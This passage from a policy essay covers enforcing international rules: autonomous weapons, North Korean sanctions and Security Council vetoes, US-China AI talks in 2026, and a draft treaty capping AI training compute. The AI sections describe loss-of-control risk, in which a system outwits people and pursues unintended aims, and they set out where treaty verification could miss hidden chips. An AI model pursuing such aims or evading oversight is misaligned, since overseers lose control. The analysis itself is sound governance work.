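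The two bans differ mainly in what states outside them would have to give up to join. An army can replace antipersonnel mines with other weapons at some cost, and many governments had found that their mines killed farmers and children long after a war. Nuclear-armed states think their survival may depend on the bomb, and no other weapon deters an attack in the same way.

### Would it work for autonomous weapons?

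Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take it to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Løvold thinks serious states will now have to pursue rules on autonomous weapons outside the Geneva convention.

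Such a treaty would probably be more effective than the nuclear ban but less effective than the landmine ban. France, Germany and Italy have substantial arms industries, so a treaty that included them would cover real weapons. But it would leave out the United States and Russia, and probably Israel. Autonomous weapons are also useful in ways that mines are not. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link, as happens constantly in Ukraine. Countries on Russia's border might leave this treaty for the same reason they left the landmine ban.

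Checking compliance would also be difficult. An inspector can count drones, but can't see from the outside whether a person has to approve each attack. That depends on software, which an army can change between flights.

A credible plan to negotiate elsewhere might still give the majority more leverage in Geneva before 2028. In November the United States and Russia risked little by refusing, because the other members stayed and kept offering weaker texts. If 98 governments were ready to leave, the objectors would have to choose between helping to write the rules and letting others write stricter ones. The United States faced that choice over landmines in 1997 and did not join the treaty.

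## North Korea and the Security Council: enforcing a rule against a nuclear-armed state

Unlike a government that stays out of a landmine treaty, North Korea has broken rules that bind it. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, worked on a bomb while it was a member, and has since defied ten binding sanctions resolutions of the UN Security Council, all of which had the votes of all five permanent members. North Korea now has perhaps 60 nuclear warheads, and the Council can no longer agree even to monitor the sanctions.

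### What the Council can order

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any nine votes are enough to decide a procedural matter, but every other decision also needs "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any one of the five can therefore defeat a resolution that the other fourteen members support. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

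Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council powers that no other international body has. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order all UN members to cut trade, transport links and diplomatic relations with a country (Article 41). If that is not enough, it can use force (Article 42). These orders override other treaties, so the Council could forbid North Korea to have nuclear weapons even after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Charter, governments were also supposed to provide troops to the Council, but they never made the necessary agreements, so the Council has to rely on willing states to do any fighting.

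A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement action against itself. Baruch tried to remove this privilege for atomic offences in 1946.

Article 108 of the UN Charter protects the veto. An amendment to the Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A single permanent member could therefore block the abolition of the veto even if the other 192 UN members supported it. Amendments that leave the veto alone can succeed, such as the one that enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen in 1965.

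### How North Korea got the bomb

In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that were less suited to making material for bombs. The freeze lasted until the agreement collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. By then the promised reactors were also years behind schedule. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

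The Council adopted its first sanctions resolution five days later and nine more by the end of 2017, all unanimously. The early ones mainly covered weapons and luxury goods. Those of 2016 and 2017 targeted the whole economy, banning exports of coal, iron ore, textiles and seafood and capping fuel imports. North Korea tested five more bombs over the same period. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments, counts more than 120 ballistic missile launches between 2006 and 2017.

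The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes yearly estimates of North Korea's nuclear arsenal. The latest figure below comes from its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and the others come from its earlier yearbooks.

| January | Estimated North Korean warheads |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 6–8 |
| 2017 | 10–20 |
| 2022 | 20 |
| 2024 | 50 |
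| 2026 | 60, with material for at least 30 more |

These numbers are rough. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, and SIPRI has changed how it counts, so some of the increase may reflect better information or a different method. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave a vaguer estimate of "a few dozen" warheads in April 2026. But nobody outside the country seems to think the arsenal has stopped growing.

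### What the sanctions did

The sanctions damaged North Korea's economy once China enforced them. South Korea's trade agency estimates that North Korean exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 4.1% in 2018.

The sanctions also gave the United States something to bargain with. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017 ended. President Trump refused, partly because North Korea would have kept enrichment plants elsewhere. The refusal looks worse in hindsight because North Korea has since expanded Yongbyon. The exterior of a further extension to the enrichment plant there was complete by late October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*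 (2026).

However, the sanctions did not stop the weapons programme. In early 2019, when sanctions were tightest, UN experts reported that the nuclear and missile programmes "remain intact" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*). North Korea also found new sources of money. Its hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to the monitoring team's findings in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). That total is more than three-quarters of the yearly export income lost between 2016 and 2018, though thieves lose part of what they steal when they launder it.

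North Korea might have built more nuclear weapons, or built them sooner, without sanctions, but nobody can measure that effect. The broad economic sanctions came ten years after the first nuclear test, when the government already had the weapons it wanted and would have had to give them up to comply.

### How the Council split

In its last sanctions resolution, in December 2017, the Council promised to act if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched six in the first five months of 2022. The United States spent nine weeks circulating a draft with tighter sanctions. On 26 May, thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. This was the Council's first split over North Korea since sanctions began, according to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

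The United Nations' official record, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*, includes both countries' reasons. China's ambassador said North Korea had taken steps to reduce tension in 2018 and the United States had not responded in kind. Russia's ambassador said nobody could expect North Korea to disarm in return for promises without guarantees. These reasons fairly describe a commitment problem. A disarmed North Korea would have to trust every later American president, and the United States had left its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years. But this problem doesn't explain why China and Russia had voted in 2017 to respond to exactly this kind of launch. By the 2022 vote, their relations with Washington were much worse, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier.

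Russia went further on 28 March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had investigated sanctions breaches since 2009. China abstained. Russia's delegate complained that the sanctions had no end date and that the panel had become a tool of the West. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the American delegate replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

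Russia had its own sanctions violations to hide. The monitoring team found that North Korea sent it shells, missiles and soldiers for the war in Ukraine and received fuel and weapons in return (Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*). The transfers in both directions broke resolutions that Russia had voted for. *Russia's Veto*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls the vote arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine the sanctions.

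Russia cannot repeal the sanctions, though. They have no expiry date, so ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto in turn. On paper, every UN member still has to obey them.

In practice, enforcement has moved outside the Council. The eleven governments formed the monitoring team in October 2024 to replace the panel, but some Council members think it lacks a UN body's authority. As of August 2026, the Council's own sanctions committee had no chair because members couldn't agree on how to divide such posts. In October the EU added three people and four organisations to its sanctions list, and ten other European countries followed (The Brussels Times, *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*, 2026). When supporters of the sanctions issued a joint statement, North Korea replied that the sanctions were "doomed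 to go bankrupt" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

China's position is harder to judge than Russia's. It would probably prefer a neighbour without nuclear weapons, and it did enforce the 2017 sanctions at some cost to its own traders. But it fears a North Korean collapse more, because that could send refugees over the border and bring American troops up to it. China therefore does not want pressure strong enough to threaten Kim's government, so this part of the dispute comes from conflicting interests.

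Kim says he won't negotiate about giving up his nuclear weapons. He inspected warheads in November 2026, and *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals* (Panda, 2026) suggests he may have been showing the United States what kind of arms control talks he would accept. A limit on the arsenal might be achievable where disarmament is not, but it would mean accepting in practice the nuclear weapons that the Council has forbidden since 2006.

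### Vetoes, retaliation and protectors

People often blame the veto for the failure to enforce rules against nuclear-armed states. But North Korea has no veto, and neither do India, Pakistan or Israel. Three separate obstacles can get in the way:

- **The legal veto.** A permanent member can stop the Council from ordering sanctions or authorising force.
- **Fear of retaliation.** Attacking a state that could answer with nuclear weapons may cost far more than leaving it alone. This would be equally true if it had broken a rule on advanced AI.
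- **A powerful protector.** A nuclear-armed state can shield an ally by using its veto, by trading with it, or by promising to defend it.

Recent cases combine these obstacles differently, which makes it possible to compare their effects.

| Case | Veto on the Council's action | Nuclear retaliation possible | Nuclear-armed protector | What opponents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–91 | None | No | None | UN sanctions, then a war authorised by the Council |
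| North Korea, 2006–17 | None on sanctions | Increasingly | China | UN sanctions, no attack |
| North Korea since 2022 | China and Russia | Yes | China and Russia | National sanctions, no attack |
| Russia since 2022 | Russia | Yes | Needs none | National sanctions, arms for Ukraine, no direct intervention |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Neither side could rely on the Council | No | Russia and China, but only diplomatically | UN and national sanctions, two rounds of attacks |

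Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Western governments then froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, restricted trade and sent Ukraine weapons, none of which required the Council's permission. They did not send troops to fight or enforce a no-fly zone. President Biden said direct conflict between NATO and Russia would mean "World War III". The veto kept the UN from ordering sanctions that every country would have had to apply, but fear of nuclear war explains much better why NATO stayed out of the fighting.

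The contrast with Iraq supports the same conclusion. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council authorised force, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within months. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but it also had a weaker army than Russia, and Kuwait's oil mattered to the countries that came to help. NATO might well have refused to fight for Ukraine, which was not a member, even if Russia had had no nuclear weapons.

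Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the targets included sites under IAEA inspection. Both governments said they had to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but the Security Council had not authorised either attack. Russia and China objected but did not fight. Their vetoes could not stop states from acting without the Council, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution against itself.

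The attacks were also a poor way to enforce the treaty. They damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but after the first round Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

North Korea complicates the comparison because it was dangerous to attack even before it had a bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days, mainly because Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea also had China's protection early on. China sent its army into Korea in 1950, fourteen years before its own first nuclear test. Nuclear weapons have since made both the risk of war and China's protection greater obstacles to enforcement.

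Removing the veto would not have changed much for North Korea. Without it, the tighter sanctions proposed in May 2022 would have passed by 13 votes to 2. But China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's trade, so the sanctions would have had little effect unless China chose to apply them. A permanent member can also easily ignore a resolution it voted for, as Russia has since done.

### What nuclear threats can achieve

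The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterrence, which uses threats to keep an opponent from acting, and compellence, which uses them to make an opponent do something or undo what it has done. Compellence is usually harder because a deterred government can pretend it never meant to act, while one that gives in to a demand does so in public.

In a 2013 article and a 2017 book, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help with compellence, the use of threats to make another state change its behaviour. They examined 210 military threats of this kind made between 1918 and 2001. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, and states without them about 32%. After allowing for other differences, such as military strength, they found that nuclear weapons gave no reliable advantage.

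Their explanation is that such threats are hard to believe. A government that used a nuclear weapon to win a border province would destroy some of what it wanted, horrify its allies and perhaps start a larger war. The same threat is much more believable from a government defending its survival. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence but of little use for blackmail.

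Other researchers read the evidence differently. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found in 2009 that nuclear-armed states were more likely to win crises against non-nuclear opponents. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads was more likely to win. The findings differ partly because success in a crisis can include defending the status quo, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at explicit demands for change.

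Their critics also point to a selection problem. A weak state may give in before a nuclear-armed one has to threaten it, so the most successful coercion may never enter the data. Nuclear-armed states may also make harder demands. The historian Francis Gavin doubts that statistics can settle the matter, because there have been few nuclear crises and each was unusual. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages. But if nuclear blackmail were highly effective in general, there should be clearer evidence of it after eighty years.

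Ukraine fits the finding fairly well. Russian leaders repeatedly hinted at nuclear use, but Western governments kept sending weapons, including tanks, fighter jets and eventually missiles that could reach into Russia. The hints may have delayed some deliveries and probably helped keep NATO forces out of the war, but they did not make Ukraine surrender or its supporters abandon it.

Nuclear weapons have not deterred every attack on the states that own them. Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases, and SIPRI says some of those bases probably have nuclear roles. In each case the attacker stopped well short of conquering the country or overthrowing its government, and nuclear weapons seem best at preventing attacks with those aims. Vipin Narang, who compared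 the strategies of smaller nuclear powers, argued that merely owning the bomb deters little and that a credible plan to use it early deters more.

North Korea can't use its arsenal to force other countries to lift sanctions, but those countries can't safely take the arsenal away by force. Demanding that North Korea disarm is also an attempt at compellence, which means using threats to make a state change its behavior, and its government thinks its survival is at stake.

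### The reason to arm

North Korean officials have often cited Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded. Iran stopped short of a bomb and suffered two rounds of attacks. Ukraine never had full control over its warheads, and Libya was far from a working weapon, so neither gave up a ready deterrent. But a worried government might conclude that a bomb would make it safer. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned in June 2026 that influential people, including some world leaders, were advocating nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

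A government seeking nuclear weapons is most likely to be attacked while it is still building them. Suppose it faces a 2% yearly risk of a major attack without the weapons and 0.5% with them. Building them takes five years, during which rivals who want to stop the programme raise the risk to 10% a year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one attack is about 45% if the government never tries to build them and 48% if it does, so arming makes it slightly less safe. If a protector or a strong conventional army keeps the risk during those five years to 3% a year, arming cuts the thirty-year risk to about 24%.

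The numbers are invented, but they show why the same lesson can lead governments to different choices. North Korea had artillery near Seoul and China next door. Iran had neither, and Israel had already bombed suspected reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A government in Iran's position could conclude that it should stay far from being able to build a weapon, or that it should build one faster and in secret. Attacks on nuclear programmes therefore discourage some governments from seeking a weapon while giving others more reason to complete one.

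Most countries have less dangerous options. In recent polls, about three-quarters of South Koreans favoured having their own nuclear weapons, but their government still relies on American protection. In Europe, Germany and other countries have sought closer nuclear cooperation with France and Britain in case the American guarantee weakens. Such arrangements limit the number of nuclear-armed states, although more countries come to rely on one for protection.

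### Attempts to limit the veto

Because of Article 108, most serious proposals try to change how permanent members use the veto without amending the Charter. In 2015 France and Mexico asked them to give it up in cases of mass atrocity, and more than 100 states have signed a similar code of conduct. The only permanent members to sign the code are France and Britain, neither of which has cast a veto since 1989. Russia, China and the United States still use theirs.

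Other governments want more permanent members. India argued in October 2026 that new permanent members without a veto would be second-class (Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”*). It also complained of a "disguised, de facto veto" that stops the reform talks from advancing, according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). Giving more members a veto might make the Council fairer, but it would also make resolutions easier to block. If each veto-holder had an independent 10% chance of vetoing a resolution, the resolution would avoid a veto about 59% of the time with the current five veto-holders and 39% of the time with nine.

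The main change so far came in April 2022, when the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The first debate, on North Korea, was scheduled for 8 June 2022 after the Chinese and Russian vetoes (Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday’s Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022)). The rule makes permanent members face questions in public, but it doesn't let the Assembly override their vetoes. Vetoes have continued on North Korea, Gaza, Iran and other subjects. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, conceded in October 2026 that the debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

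On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have extended the UN mission in Western Sahara, ending the mission after 35 years. The two countries disagreed over whether to call Morocco's autonomy plan the only basis for negotiations. Russia had its own draft to renew the existing mission, so both countries apparently wanted to keep it but lost it in a distribution conflict. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the General Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work. It set a precedent in 1956, when it sent peacekeepers to Egypt after Britain and France had vetoed action over their own invasion. But Egypt had agreed to admit them, and the Assembly can't order sanctions or send troops into a country without its consent.

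The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an inventive way around the veto. Normally the Council has to vote to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can block them. Under the resolution that endorsed the deal, the old UN sanctions would return thirty days after a participant formally complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

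Russia and China had accepted the mechanism in 2015 but now called its use invalid. In September 2026 they vetoed a panel of experts to monitor the restored sanctions. China's delegate blamed the American withdrawal from the deal and the two rounds of attacks "in the midst of negotiations". As with North Korea, the sanctions formally remain in place, but two permanent members refuse to help enforce them.

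## Advanced AI: talks between the United States and China, and drafts of a treaty

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be, so the Security Council has no such limit to enforce. The United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest systems, have discussed AI's risks on and off since 2023. By late November 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had promised to hold back its own AI development.

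### Why these two countries

People who want an international agreement on AI worry about several dangers. Criminals could use AI to attack power grids or design a pathogen. A government might strike first if it feared that a rival's AI would soon be able to disable its nuclear deterrent. Treaty proposals mostly address loss of control, in which a company builds a system that can outwit people and that pursues aims its developers never intended. Developers train these systems rather than write them line by line, so they can't simply find an unwanted aim and delete it.

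Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that is far more pessimistic than most of the field.

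A system that escaped human control would not stay in the country that built it, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two would therefore provide some time, but other countries would eventually need to join.

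### Three summits in 2026

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before Biden left office. Biden and Xi agreed at their last meeting that humans, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced a dialogue on AI afterwards but gave no date. The United States issued no matching statement in the days after the summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. The US trade representative said controls on chip exports had not come up. By July, former American officials were arguing that safety talks would serve US security by giving the country some insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China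 AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

The first session took place in September as part of the trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought cybersecurity was a promising place to start because both countries are vulnerable.

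Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said the visit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) confirmed both. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

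The White House also announced that the two countries would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The name is confusing because American officials use it for all AI, including systems already on sale, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical AI that is much smarter than people at everything.

Before the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The day after the summit, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

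The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither this report nor Xinhua's longer one in Chinese mentions military decisions, though the longer one says Trump listed super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The military understanding therefore rests on Bessent's statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

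| Subject | What the two governments announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Whether it can decide anything |
| Incidents | A direct channel | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Military use | Human involvement in major operations, by Bessent's account | What "major" and "involvement" mean |
| Development | Nothing | Any limit on the size or ability of AI systems |
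| Verification | Nothing | How either side would check on the other |

The channel could still be useful. If an AI system broke into a foreign network without orders from its government, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, without having to give up any missiles. But a government that warns its rival about an accident also reveals a weakness, so both may stay silent when a warning matters most.

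These promises were easy to make. Neither army is known to have wanted machines to start a major operation on their own, and outsiders could not tell whether a person had really made the decision, which was also true of the autonomous weapons discussed in Geneva.

### Chips as a weapon in the race

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power on chips they could not import. Four days later Bessent said this remote access had been cut back, AsiaOne reported.

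The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Trump loosened the limits in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of its second-tier chips. But by May 2026 none had reportedly arrived, according to CSIS, because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases. Bessent confirmed in November that there were few Chinese orders, and said China was trying to build its own supply chain.

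American officials defend the controls as a way to stay ahead. Companies need thousands of chips to train a leading model, so a country with fewer chips can train fewer and smaller models. Critics, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. CSIS estimates that American models are only months ahead, partly because Chinese developers have allegedly trained their own models on the answers of American ones, which takes far less computing power.

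The controls have a mixed effect on the chances of a treaty. They have given the United States and its allies practice in tracking chips, which any serious agreement would require. But inspectors could monitor chip production much more easily while a handful of companies make nearly all of it than if China had a separate industry. The controls also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is another way to keep China behind.

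### The United Nations and the AI summits

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, and neither can give orders to governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly report on the evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member, as well as to companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

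On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Council could issue binding orders, but the United States and China could each veto any resolution that limited their own companies.

Governments have also held a series of AI summits since 2023. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. At the latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration, but the text focused on spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios,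 who led the American delegation, said there that his government rejected global governance of AI.

These meetings include many countries that don't build advanced AI but would live with its effects, so they are more representative than a summit of two presidents. But a majority there couldn't make either of the two leading countries stop building it. The scientific panel may be the most useful in the long run, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is have little reason to accept the same limits.

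### A draft treaty to stop short of superintelligence

Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement in November 2025, with articles, definitions and a commentary. They modelled parts of it on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test for that ability, and developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The draft therefore limits the computing power and research that go into making AI.

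Training a model takes an enormous number of small calculations. The draft sets its limits by the total number in a training run.

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³ in further training of an older model | Banned |

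These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, which they could keep running but could not improve much. Self-driving cars, medicine and other specialised uses could get exemptions.

**Chips.** Within 120 days, each member would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would declare them to an international technical body and keep them where inspectors could monitor them. Private companies could still own and use the chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

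**Research.** The draft would ban work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹, too few for the monitoring rules to apply.

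The draft treaty would make the United States and China the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus and can overrule the technical body. Either could therefore block a challenge inspection, including one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

**Countries outside the agreement.** Members would refuse to sell AI chips or the machines for making them to non-members, similar to the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty. This has a good chance of working on most countries because so few companies supply these products. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and industry would have a strong reason to join.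 The threat would be much weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry.

**Enforcement.** Members would respond to a breach with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, they could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, and the draft mentions ways to switch off chips remotely. The hardest question about the plan is whether anyone could do this to a country with nuclear weapons.

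A treaty like this would give governments new powers over companies and scientists. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Critics could reasonably object that this would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a company succeeds in building superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer could control the most powerful technology in history. That answer is only as strong as the case that superintelligence is coming. If it isn't, the world would accept the surveillance and give up better AI for very little benefit.

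The draft has also become dated. In August 2025 it was reasonable to assume that existing models could not speed up AI research much by themselves. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. Besides checking whether anyone is training new models, inspectors might therefore have to check what finished models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

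### What inspectors could find

Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on missiles. An AI treaty would be harder to verify, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a model the treaty forbids. Inspectors would need to combine several methods, some of which are not ready.

| Method | Ready? | What it can show | What it can miss |
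|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity use | Yes | Large data centres | What the chips are doing |
| Chip production and sales records | Mostly | New chips that go missing | Chips sold earlier or smuggled |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Yes | Whether declared chips have moved or been switched on | Undeclared sites |
| Slow connections between chips | Partly | They make large-scale training impractical | New methods that need less communication |
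| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Needs development | False declarations | Work on undeclared chips |
| Monitoring built into chips | Two to five years for a strong version | How chips are used, from a distance | Older chips without it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Secret research | Projects whose staff stay loyal or afraid |

The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so the basic tools are familiar. The newest part of verification is telling permitted computing from forbidden computing. Training spreads one task over many chips that constantly exchange results, while running a finished model needs much less traffic between chips. A data centre with slow enough cables can therefore run finished models but not train new ones. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft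 would require the owner to switch them off.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem than declared ones. The next table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find secret data centres with a calculation of what those centres could do. The calculation assumes, as theirs does, that the chips work at half their theoretical speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
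|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly low | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 4 months |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, and others might never notice. But the limit includes a wide safety margin. If a dangerous system needed a run a thousand times larger, the same hidden chips would take 32 years. Verification could therefore miss small breaches and still achieve the agreement's purpose.

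This depends on stopping research too. Five years of progress at the historical rate would cut those 32 years to about seven weeks. Counting chips is far easier than finding out whether a few people in a closed laboratory have had a better idea. Scher and his co-authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to make monitoring them conceivable. But a secret project would need only a small fraction of them.

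Close inspection also has the drawback that Coe and Vaynman described for weapons. The draft would let inspectors examine the code and data for every medium-sized training run, which companies guard as trade secrets. Military and intelligence agencies also have data centres, and neither government would readily open them to the other. The draft allows more limited physical access at sensitive sites, but a government would probably hide a forbidden project at such a site.

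### When it would end

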